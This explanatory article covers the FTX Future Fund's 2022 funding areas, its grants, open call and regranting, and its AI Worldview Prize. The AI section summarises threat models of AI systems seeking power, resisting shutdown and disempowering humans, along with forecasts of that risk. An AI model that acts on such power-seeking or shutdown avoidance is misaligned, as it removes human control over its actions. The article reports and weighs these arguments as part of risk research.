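# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 "Areas of Interest" page and its funding priorities

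## What was the Future Fund, and what did its "Areas of Interest" page list?

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened to the public on 28 February 2022 and lasted less than nine months. Its staff resigned that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had made its donors rich, collapsed. The fund's website had a page titled "Areas of Interest", which described ten broad fields it wanted to fund, from artificial intelligence to the governance of space.

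The fund was part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the exchange FTX, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) described Bankman-Fried as having set out at twenty to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible to give it away. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, all colleagues from FTX or its sister trading firm Alameda Research, also made major contributions. The fund's page had no separate area for climate change or global poverty, but the foundation had other programmes. It had started a climate initiative in July 2021, according to EA Forum's *FTX Foundation*, and the fund's description of itself, reproduced in Cypherhunter's *Future Fund*, referred readers to other parts of the foundation for work on both causes.

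The Future Fund launched with a team of four. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, was a philosopher who had been a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young economics researcher; William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism; and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a philosopher and legal scholar. They planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Four people could not study ten fields closely at that pace, so they planned to rely on outsiders. Anyone could apply in an open call, and independent "regrantors" would get budgets from which to recommend grants. People outside the team could learn its priorities from the areas page.

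The fund was part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many of the movement's members are longtermists, who think that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, partly because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermists rank such risks above even very deadly disasters that people could recover from, because an existential catastrophe would also destroy the future that would have followed. According to Metaculus' *Future Fund*, the fund judged projects by how they would improve humanity's odds of surviving and flourishing for thousands of years or longer.

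### The ten areas

BitDegree's *FTX Announced 1 Billion Future Fund for Startup Projects*, a news item on the launch, copied the names of the areas from the fund's website, starting with Artificial Intelligence. Most of these names are best understood from what the fund paid for or asked people to propose. In June 2022 the Future Fund (2022) published its first grantmaking update, with totals for each area and, separately, a few dozen example grants. The fund did not match the examples to the areas, so readers mostly have to infer each grant's area from its subject.

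**Artificial Intelligence.** The team's two main fears about advanced AI were that humans would lose control of it and that it would concentrate power in a few hands. The Future Fund (2022) later put these fears at the centre of a prize competition. Its grants included $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, and collaborators to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and up to $490,000 for a summer programme in machine learning and AI safety for as many as 100 students.

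**Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe.** This area covered two stages of a disaster. For the first, the Future Fund (2022) used this label on the model entry in a competition for new project ideas, an "early detection center" that would collect samples from wastewater or travellers and scan all the genetic material in them. Such a scan could detect a new pathogen, while existing systems mostly look for known ones. Related funding included $1.2 million for SecureBio, which was working on the screening of synthetic DNA orders, early warning and protective equipment, and a $10 million investment in HelixNano for early trials of a vaccine against all variants of Covid-19.

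Work on recovering from catastrophes is less familiar than work on preventing them. One of the fund's project ideas was to make sure survivors of a nuclear war or a worst-case pandemic would have the tools and knowledge to rebuild industry, and to test this with drills in which people try to recreate key technologies using only what survivors would have. The longtermist reasoning is presumably that recovery work can protect the long-term future even if prevention fails, because a catastrophe that kills most people is not existential if the rest can rebuild.

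**Epistemic institutions** are the bodies and practices through which a society finds out what is true. They matter to a longtermist fund because a society that judges evidence badly is likely to mishandle every other risk on the list. The project ideas included prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices show what the crowd expects, and standing panels of experts who would answer the same important questions every year. Regrantors recommended $2 million for the Swift Centre, a team of professional forecasters, $1 million for the prediction market Manifold, $500,000 for a project to label misinformation and bad reasoning in news articles, and $200,000 for a programming language for estimating under uncertainty. These four grants total $3.7 million, close to the regrantors' total of about $4 million for this area, so they probably belong to it.

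**Values and Reflective Processes.** This area is the hardest to define. The name suggests a concern with people's moral views and how they revise them. If the values that prevail in the coming decades last for a very long time, their mistakes will last too, so a fund thinking thousands of years ahead would want those values to be good, or at least open to correction. One project idea that seems to belong here was to support new political jurisdictions that try different forms of government, on the grounds that good ideas are more likely to prevail when there is more experimentation. A commenter on the launch post asked whether the fund would support academic research, including research into how moral values shift across cultures. Beckstead replied that it was open to academic research relevant to its mission or its areas. By mid-June the fund had counted 13 grants in this area, but none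 of the examples in its update obviously belongs there.

**Economic Growth.** A $1 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists for three years of work on high-skill immigration and AI policy probably falls partly here, since one of the fund's project ideas argued that such immigration benefits the American and world economies. Demographic decline, which CryptoPotato picked out in its launch coverage as one of the fund's more ambitious ideas, is also relevant to growth. This area drew a challenge within a day of the launch.

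**Great Power Relations.** This area covers how the strongest states deal with one another. A war between them could turn nuclear, and rivalry short of war can push each side to develop dangerous technology in haste. The fund's largest related grant was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that would spend it on nuclear weapons policy, research into global priorities and other longtermist causes. Judging by the category totals, the fund counted that grant under "Other", a heading it added when it did its accounts, rather than here, perhaps because the team thought the grant's purposes were too mixed for any other category.

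**Space Governance.** Some of the page's reasoning survives in a project idea for a mock constitutional convention on how to govern space settlement or international institutions in the long term. The project idea cited the page for the belief that the start of space settlement could be a turning point in human history, apparently because rules made early may govern whatever people later build on other worlds. The Future Fund said in June that the area had been "very exploratory". The team had offered it as food for thought and received fewer interesting proposals than it had hoped.

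**Empowering Exceptional People.** A passage that a commenter copied from the page fits this area best, although the commenter did not say which section it came from. In it, the fund said it wanted outstanding professionals, academics and students to be able to "step away from their current line of work or research" and turn to problems that matter for the long-term future. It suggested fellowships, prizes, higher pay, start-up incubators and teaching buyouts, in which a funder pays a university to release a professor from teaching. The fund also granted $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship for scholarships and a summer programme for gifted high-school students, and $300,000 to Ray Amjad to search for top young students around the world. This approach assumes that talent is scarce and badly distributed, and that a few able people working on a neglected problem can make a large difference.

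**Effective Altruism.** The fund wanted to build up the movement it came from. About $14 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. Regrantors gave $100,000 towards prizes for essays criticising the movement's ideas and work. Growing a movement can multiply the effect of its other work if the recruits go on to do useful things, but it can also lead to activity that mainly serves the movement. The team seems to have shared some of this concern, since after the open call it wished that people in effective altruism would propose work that was "less meta and more object-level".

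**Research That Can Help Us Improve.** "Us" most likely means people trying to make the long-term future go better, including the fund. An entrant in the ideas competition used this label, along with two others, for research on how longtermist donors should invest their money, given that they care unusually strongly about certain scenarios and may expect a different future than other investors do. This was the entrant's reading, not the fund's, but it fits the name. Only four of the fund's first 262 grants and investments were in this category.

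### How to read the list

On 1 March 2022, a commenter called JackM asked whether the order of the areas on the page was a rough ranking. Beckstead replied that it was not, and that the team disagreed internally about how to rank the areas. He did give a partial ranking, saying that the team had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biorisk than in economic growth. The June update supports this, since the Future Fund referred there to its "top priorities" and reported that applications focused squarely on them had a much higher success rate than the 4 per cent for the open call overall.

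No area had a dedicated programme officer, the person at a foundation who specialises in a field, gets to know the people in it and looks for grants to make. Beckstead and colleagues explained that they did not know how many good projects they would find if they looked into each area more deeply, and they wanted to learn more before choosing where to specialise. They therefore had different degrees of conviction about the ten areas, though applicants could not have told this from the list of names. Beckstead had years of experience with AI and biorisk grants, while space governance was included largely to see what projects would turn up.

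### Two challenges from readers

JackM had asked about the order because economic growth looked out of place. Effective altruists who wanted to improve the far future had generally preferred more targeted work, such as reducing a specific existential risk or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones (differential technological development). Longtermists have reason to question the value of faster growth. If humanity survives for thousands of years, growing faster now mostly makes people rich sooner, whereas extinction means they never become rich. Faster growth may also bring dangerous technologies sooner. But a stagnant society may be more prone to conflict and less able to pay for its own protection.

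Beckstead argued the point more briefly, writing that the issues in the page's section on growth were good from a longtermist point of view and that the team would like to see what ideas people put forward. This is a thin defence, but it fits a fund that was still exploring, and Beckstead had conceded in the same reply that growth was not an area the team was confident about.

A commenter also challenged the fund's stated purpose of improving humanity's prospects, asking why it excluded non-human sentience. Beckstead replied that the team did count non-human sentient beings as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter in their own right. He said the team wrote about humanity because "the human trajectory is the main factor we can influence" for the long-run benefit of both humans and non-humans.

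That settles who counts, but the rest of the case depends on a prediction that what is good for humanity's long-term course will be good for other creatures as well. Someone who expects a richer and larger humanity to farm more animals, in worse conditions, has reason to doubt it. Beckstead told another reader, who could find nothing about animals on the site, that the FTX Foundation had paid for animal work before and almost certainly would again, but that the Future Fund would do so only where there was a good case that it was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

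### The fund and Open Philanthropy

Much of the list resembled the priorities of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy was the dominant funder in effective altruism. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, which summarises a forum post from before FTX collapsed, reports that it and the charity evaluator GiveWell controlled about 80 per cent of the movement's grants. One commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy already had more money than it could find projects for, and asked what a second fund with overlapping causes would add.

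Beckstead agreed that the fund's work overlapped with Open Philanthropy's, calling the two "highly continuous" and their worldviews very similar. He hoped the fund's methods would be new, namely the open call with its published areas and project ideas, the regranting and perhaps prizes, which might launch projects that would not otherwise have happened. The fund also copied Open Philanthropy's rule that universities could add no more than 10 per cent to a grant for overheads.

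Other readers looked for a sharper difference. JackM suggested that Open Philanthropy neglected very large projects and tended to fund existing organisations instead of proposing new ones. Jonas Vollmer thought that Open Philanthropy already funded very large projects and proposed new organisations, and that the Future Fund would mainly contribute extra grantmaking capacity and experiments with mechanisms. Beckstead agreed about capacity. JackM also suggested, more convincingly, that the two differed because Open Philanthropy was not solely longtermist. Only about a fifth of its budget went to longtermist causes, according to the same Longterm Wiki summary, whereas the Future Fund put its whole budget there.

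The first months of grants support Beckstead's account of the overlap. Of the roughly $132 million the Future Fund had committed by mid-June, about $73 million went to grants its own staff had found, the kind of work Beckstead knew well from Open Philanthropy. The team had expected that the best of these would mostly have been funded anyway. Regranting came to only $31 million, but most of those grants went to opportunities the team thought it would not otherwise have known about.

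## How did the page describe the risks of AI?

The "Areas of Interest" page introduced AI with a short passage on the good and bad things the technology could do this century. The Future Fund quoted the passage on 23 September 2022, when it announced the AI Worldview Prize, a competition for work that would change the team's mind about AI. The announcement also gave probabilities for some of these ideas, which showed fairly precisely how worried the fund's chief executive was.

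### Automated research and very fast growth

The team thought AI was the development "most likely to dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity this century". The page said AI was already posing problems with transparency, interpretability, algorithmic bias and robustness. Transparency is whether outsiders can find out how a developer built a system and what it is used for. Interpretability is whether anyone can explain why the system produces a given output. A system is biased if it treats some groups of people systematically worse than others, and it lacks robustness if it fails in conditions that differ from its training data. The page covered these four problems in one sentence, and the rest of the passage was about AI that did not yet exist.

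The team expected that advanced AI could "before too long" automate scientific and technological discovery, leading to economic growth "well over 10% per year". The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years. At 10 per cent it would double in about seven. The fund cited a 2017 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and a 2021 report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. The argument in this literature is that new ideas raise output but take researchers to find, and the supply of human researchers grows slowly. If software could do the research, some of the extra output could pay for more computers to find more ideas, making growth self-reinforcing. Growth could still stall if some essential task proved hard to automate, because that task would limit everything that depends on it.

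Several economists who reviewed Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy had already doubted this. A commenter on the Future Fund's announcement, nostalgebraist, collected the reviews. Ben Jones thought growth of 30 per cent a year was very unlikely, and Dietrich Vollrath put the chance at about zero. Paul Gaggl accepted that growth could become very fast but doubted it would last. Aschenbrenner, of the Future Fund's own team, had also reviewed the report and found little to disagree with. Davidson replied that he had answered each review and that the quotations made the reviewers sound more negative than they were. Growth of 30 per cent is also much faster than the fund's 10 per cent, so an economist could reject Davidson's conclusion and still think the fund might be right.

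### Loss of control and concentration of power

The team hoped that advanced AI would bring enormous progress against global poverty, animal suffering, early death and debilitating disease. It also feared two new problems. One was that AI systems could acquire undesirable objectives and pursue power in unintended ways, leaving humans with little or no control over the future. The other was that people with an edge in AI could gain massive influence and do lasting damage by misusing it.

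An AI system that worked as its owners intended could still concentrate power. Better alignment might make this worse, since a dictator could use aligned AI as a police force that never disobeys. The area's broad name, "Artificial Intelligence", fit the risks of both misalignment and concentrated power better than "alignment" would have. The Future Fund's launch post called the area "the safe development of artificial intelligence", which could also include work on misuse by people.

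The team recommended three works on the two problems. In the blog series *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, mainly argued that AI able to automate science and technology could arrive this century and make it the most important in history. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the standard account of how a very capable machine could become dangerous. Bostrom argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He also discussed how one project might get far enough ahead to dominate the world, which makes the book relevant to concentration of power as well.

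The third work, Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, is the most quantitative. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, split the argument that people could lose control of AI into six premises. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates to get about a 5 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. None of the three works is mainly about people misusing AI.

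### The AI Worldview Prize

The fund announced the prize partly because it was unsure of its own priorities. The team thought it "really possible" that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong aspects of the problem. The team strongly suspected that at least one of these was true. Depending on the answer, the fund could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, although it had given only about $20 million of its first $132 million to AI. The team also wanted a bold test of prizes as a way of giving money.

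The largest prizes were for moving the fund's probabilities on three propositions:

| Proposition | Probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

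AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here meant AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that transformed the world as deeply as that would. Human extinction caused by AI automatically counted as such a transformation, even if it produced no economic growth.

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for the best critique of its position, whether or not the entry moved a probability past a threshold. It promised at least six prizes in all, and the smallest were $15,000 each.

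The team would judge the entries itself, but acknowledged that entrants might not trust people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI to admit a mistake. It therefore asked the forecasting company Good Judgment to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The panel would independently review some of the entries and could secure a prize for an entrant the fund had passed over, though in the largest categories that prize might be only $200,000. The team conceded that superforecasters had a proven record only on shorter-term questions and described them as "a lay jury".

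The probabilities were Beckstead's own and, according to a footnote, did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or its funders. He meant them as fair betting odds, not as the output of a tested model. One commenter, Guy Raveh, found it strange to spend so much on changing one person's views instead of looking for arguments that would persuade many people.

Beckstead based his estimate of the risk of catastrophe largely on Carlsmith's analysis, though he thought its final figure might be somewhat low. His estimate of when AGI would arrive rested partly on his beliefs that computers would eventually be able to do whatever brains can do and that hardware and algorithms would keep improving for decades. He also considered Davidson's estimate of an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, which came from a deliberately simple method that ignores most details of the technology. Recent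 progress had impressed Beckstead enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had moved him far from his other estimates.

### What Beckstead's numbers imply

Beckstead did not give a probability for AGI by 2070, which is needed to turn his 15 per cent into an overall risk. He did say that his forecast was roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much weight at the beginning of the century as at the end. The fund did not publish the following calculation, which is based on that description.

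Suppose the yearly chance of AGI falls in a straight line from late 2022 to 2100, ending at half its starting value, and adds up to 60 per cent. It then starts at about 1.03 percentage points a year and ends at about 0.52. By the start of 2043 the total is just under 20 per cent, which matches Beckstead's stated figure. By 2070 it is about 42 per cent. Multiplying by the chance of catastrophe gives

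0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06,

or about a 6 per cent chance that people develop AGI by 2070 and then suffer an existential catastrophe because they lose control of it.

This is close to Carlsmith's 5 per cent. But Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that the kind of system he was worried about would be feasible by 2070, so his estimate of the risk if such systems were feasible was about 8 per cent, roughly half of Beckstead's. The comparison is loose, because Carlsmith's definition of these systems differs from the fund's definition of AGI.

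The 6 per cent figure also leaves out concentration of power, because none of the three propositions covered it. The omission was clearest when a commenter called elifland asked Beckstead about a future in which AGI faithfully serves someone's values but those values are mistaken, for example by giving no weight to animal suffering. Beckstead replied that this would not count for the question, "but would be a really big deal!" Another commenter, Noah Scales, would enter only if he could write about existential catastrophe from concentrated power.

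Michael Dickens liked the idea of the prize but pointed out that someone who showed the fund was working on the wrong aspects of AI seemed unable to win, even though the team had named that possibility itself. Beckstead answered that the team had wanted to start with something it could explain and judge relatively cleanly. The smaller prizes for work that informed the fund's overall perspective might have covered such an entry, but the largest prizes were for changing the three numbers. This was a reasonable way to run a first contest, but the fund offered much more money to test one of its two worries than the other.

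### Entries that disputed the framing

Entrants disagreed with Beckstead in both directions. Among the posts listed under LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* tag, a writer called porby argued that strong general AI was coming soon, and Ted Sanders later argued that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1 per cent likely.

The highest-scoring post on that list was *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts (Grace, 2022). Grace first laid out the usual argument for loss of control, which is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be bad for humans, and that they will be capable enough to get their way. She then looked for gaps in each step. For instance, she argued that "goal-directed" is vague. A system can be useful because it tends to achieve things, without pursuing a single aim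 wherever it leads, but the argument seems to need something closer to that single-minded pursuit. Grace also questioned whether AI systems would develop goals fundamentally opposed to human values.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied point by point. They argued that earlier work had already answered some of her objections and that the others no longer applied if the argument was stated slightly differently. They thought existing alignment techniques were probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Even if they were right that the argument could be repaired, Grace had shown that the popular version was looser than many people assumed. The fund's prize was about how likely the repaired version was to be true, which is a separate question.

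*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* (yieldthought, 2022) challenges the prize's choice of questions more directly. It argues for worrying less about well-meaning researchers who build a machine with the wrong goals and more about people who use power stupidly or selfishly. The second worry is very close to the concern about concentration of power on the page itself. The post scored 14 on LessWrong, against 385 for Grace's, so people who followed the contest there paid it little attention.

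### The successor contest and the superforecasters

The fund never awarded the prizes, because its team resigned in November with more than a month of the competition left. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in its place, offering $225,000 (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It accepted work first posted after 23 September 2022, partly so that people who had started writing for the Future Fund would publish what they had. The new contest kept the questions about AGI by 2043 and catastrophe from loss of control and, like the original, included no question about concentration of power.

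*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions and six winners. Most of the winners seem to have argued that AI was less dangerous or further off. For example, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and David Wheaton argued that AI systems were very unlikely to become deceptive by default. The judges did not endorse every conclusion and thought that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, so the results are better evidence of which arguments were worth answering than of what Open Philanthropy came to believe.

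The Future Fund had also started a project to have superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took it over with a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, set the forecasters' median answers beside his own:

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
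|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build advanced, planning AI systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This ends in the disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
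| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that such systems would be built and would be hard to align. They were far less worried about what would happen next, presumably because they expected people to notice the failures and stop them. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. He found few of the written arguments persuasive, and he thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, where a good forecasting record is less relevant.

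Good Judgment also asked its forecasters questions very close to those of the prize. They gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, almost the same as the 42 per cent implied by Beckstead's trapezoid. But they put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if it came by then, at 6 per cent, compared with his 15. Their figure was just below the 7 per cent at which the fund would have paid $500,000, although the prize depended on what Beckstead came to believe. The forecasters therefore disagreed with Beckstead mainly about how dangerous AGI would be.

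### The forecasts in late 2026

Four years later, Beckstead's dates look late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The trapezoid above gives a chance of about 5 per cent for AGI by then. The definitions differ, but AI that capable would very probably transform the world enough to meet the fund's definition.

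Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project relied most on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate is early evidence for the page's idea that AI could automate discovery, at least in AI research. It surprised even forecasters who had expected fast progress, since their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. On loss of control, Lifland and his colleagues thought companies were not on track to align such systems. This judgement about preparation does not establish whether Beckstead's 15 per cent was too high or too low.

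The predicted growth has not appeared. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures are total increases over about two years, not increases in the yearly growth rate. They also come from extra spending, much of it on imported equipment, whereas the page was about growth from new discoveries. Furman saw small signs of higher productivity but called them "debatable and not large".

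*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that AI's effect on productivity growth appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. The fund had written that very fast growth could come "before too long", but only once AI was automating science and technology in general. In 2026 most American firms were still using AI lightly or not at all.

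## What did the page and the Project Ideas list tell people seeking money?

The areas page was about problems. On a separate page, Project Ideas, the Future Fund team described specific things it wanted someone to build to address them. CryptoPotato counted more than 37 ideas at the launch. Each had a name, one or more of the ten areas as labels, and a short explanation.

These explanations were short. The "Early detection center" entry, which the Future Fund offered as the model for new ideas, took four sentences to describe the problem of late detection, the gap in existing systems and the product the team wanted. An applicant still had to work out where to take samples, what the scanning would cost and who would act on an alarm.

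One of the AI ideas was to offer prizes for solving alignment problems. A post from the research group Rethink Priorities gave three examples of problems that the Future Fund considered worth a prize. Researchers could fully reverse-engineer a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. They could make a vision system almost immune to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool it, without reducing its average performance. Or they could solve the problem that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was then working on. All three are far narrower than the fear that humans will lose control of the future, because judges must be able to tell when someone has solved a prize problem. The Rethink Priorities researcher doubted that the field had yet agreed on questions important enough for a very large prize and clear enough for outsiders to tackle.

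The team said the list was not exhaustive, so applicants could take up a listed idea or propose their own within an area.

### The Project Ideas Competition

The fund also invited the public to suggest additions to the list until 7 March, a week after the launch, and offered $5,000 for each idea it liked enough to put on its website. It received close to 1,000 submissions, about twice as many as it had expected. It chose six winners, gave 15 honourable mentions $1,000 each, and paid Fin Moorhouse $5,000 for a list of projects that was in the wrong format for the site. No idea seemed exceptional enough for more than the standard prize, so the awards totalled about $50,000.

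Three of the six winning ideas were about AI. Elizabeth Barnes proposed a company that would collect careful human judgements for alignment researchers, such as whether a critique of an argument was good. Marc-Everin Carauleanu proposed an organisation to supply training data for alignment research, and the two ideas were similar enough that Beckstead expected to list only one of them or a blend of both. Mark Xu wanted detailed, realistic stories of how the present might turn into the future. Mackenzie Arnold's idea was about biorisk. He pointed out that drug regulators apply much the same standards in a catastrophe as in normal times, and suggested work on rules allowing somewhat risky treatments against a far worse threat. The other two winners proposed support for independent researchers and a translation service for writing on effective altruism.

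The honourable mentions covered more of the areas. They included a global campaign against lead paint (economic growth), an organisation to protect the interests of sentient AI systems (partly values and reflective processes), and studies of how well past grants had turned out (research that can help us improve). Some entrants went outside the ten areas. One proposed "moral circle expansion" as a new area for a project to stop factory farming from spreading into space, and another filed a plan to buy a leading academic journal under "Metascience", but neither won anything.

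Entrants could post their ideas as comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers voted on them, or send them privately. After the results, a commenter on the competition post by the Future Fund (2022) compared the votes with the awards and found that only three of the six winners had posted publicly. Those three had an average score of 20, against 52 for the 21 most popular public entries, and none ranked in the top 75. The honourable mentions matched the votes better, as eight of the nine public ones were in the top 75 and four were in the top 11.

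Readers' votes were a poor guide to which ideas would win, though three winners is a very small sample, and all three were still in roughly the top hundred on the forum's most-commented post. Another commenter suspected that most readers never got to the bottom of the page, so the votes may also partly reflect when people posted.

The team already knew most of the ideas it liked, perhaps because the original list was good, because a contest on the movement's own forum mostly reached people who thought like the team, or both. The entries helped mainly by reminding the team of projects it had forgotten or by explaining them clearly. It found concrete proposals far more useful than general calls for research, and it was sceptical of services for effective altruists that ordinary businesses could provide.

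### The terms of the open call

The fund accepted applications from 28 February to 21 March. Beckstead and colleagues were particularly keen on "massively scalable" projects, meaning ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Both companies and non-profits could apply, for any amount. On its Approach page, which CryptoPotato quoted, the fund told applicants that a high chance of failure was acceptable if the upside was big enough. The form asked how much money a project could use each year at its largest, and founders of new organisations had to send a one-minute video that followed the guidelines of Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. These terms resembled a venture capital firm's more than a traditional foundation's.

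Small applicants were welcome too. When a reader asked whether the offer to free professionals from their current work was only for organisations that would run fellowships, Beckstead replied that professionals could apply directly. Academics could also apply, subject to the 10 per cent cap on university overheads. A commenter, Charles He, explained that universities often add 25 to 40 per cent or more to a grant for overheads, but some accept less if the funder has publicly set a lower rate. On $500,000 of research costs, a 10 per cent cap would save the fund $150,000 compared with a 40 per cent rate.

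### How the open call went

The team received more than 1,700 applications and aimed to decide on most of them within 14 days. Split among four people, that would be about 30 applications each per day, although outside advisers helped. The team decided on a large majority within roughly two weeks, but about 12 per cent took longer, for reasons such as being complicated or coming from unfamiliar fields. By 5 April applicants were publicly asking when they would hear, and a month after the deadline the team still had about 30 applications to finish.

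Two days before the deadline, a commenter called MatthiasSa had worried that a small team judging brief proposals this quickly might rely on applicants' eminence. That would favour well-known people at elite institutions and established effective altruist organisations, and the fund would miss people who could take its ideas into new communities.

The outcome was partly what MatthiasSa had feared. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that they had hoped to attract sympathetic outsiders, such as technology founders who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, but few came forward. Most of the interesting applications were from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. A large majority of all applications had little to do with the fund's goals, so this pattern does not show that the reviewers favoured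 famous names. The call was also open for only three weeks, and a commenter, Locke_USA, doubted that this was enough time for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a fundable plan. Another commenter, Minh Nguyen, had connections to effective altruism and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, but heard of the fund only in mid-April.

The fund accepted 69 applications, or 4 per cent. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten, and the acceptance rates depended heavily on that score:

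| First reviewer's score | Share of applications | Share of these that the fund accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 4% |
| 4 or higher | 43% | 9% |
| 6 or higher | 20% | 18% |

About 60 of the 69 successful applications therefore scored six or higher, and an application with a lower score had less than a 1 per cent chance of success. One person's quick first reading predicted the result very well, so MatthiasSa had reason to worry about what that reading was based on.

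Many applicants misunderstood the invitation to think big. Some requested tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, when the team wanted projects that would start small and grow once they showed signs of working. This was understandable because the launch post emphasised how much a project might eventually spend and set no limit on requests. Most grants were far smaller, and 49 of the 69 grants were between $50,000 and $500,000.

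The list of ideas worked about as well as the team had expected. Beckstead and colleagues thought it had played a major role in shaping a few of the projects they funded, including Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of experts in many fields. In biosecurity, the call also brought in work they might not otherwise have considered, such as research on inactivating viruses with electromagnetic radiation. It brought in less such work in other areas, with the notable exception of Levine's alignment research.

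The team thought the call had gone somewhat worse than expected but had been worth the time and money. It took about twice as long as they had hoped, largely because they spent so long debating borderline cases. Many applicants had "shoehorned" their projects into an area of interest, and applications were often vague. In any future call, the team would ask applicants to say more concretely what they would do and how it would improve humanity's chances. In March Beckstead had expected to hold more calls, but this was the only one.

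### Regranting

The other main way for outsiders to get money was through a regrantor. The Future Fund started with 21 regrantors and had more than 100 by June. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The fund's staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved the grant within 72 hours. They were less likely to approve money for organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because regranting was meant to find new things. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were.

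In one case, a regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and recommended funding Leach to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm. Leach had not been looking for a grant and probably would not have received one through an open call with a fixed deadline.

By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments, and regranting was the funding method the team was most excited about. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and been given more. The team estimated that about 80 per cent of the money went to grants it would probably have been happy to make even without deferring much to the regrantor. That is reassuring about the grants' quality, but the fund also hoped that regrantors would cover its blind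 spots, which required some grants that its own staff would not have chosen.

The team also reported that regranting took less than half as much of its time per dollar as the open call. A commenter, Dominik Peters, asked whether the fund's comparisons of value per hour included regrantors' time. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought a fair comparison would be hard because an open call also takes more time from applicants. More than 1,600 applicants to the fund's open call received no money.

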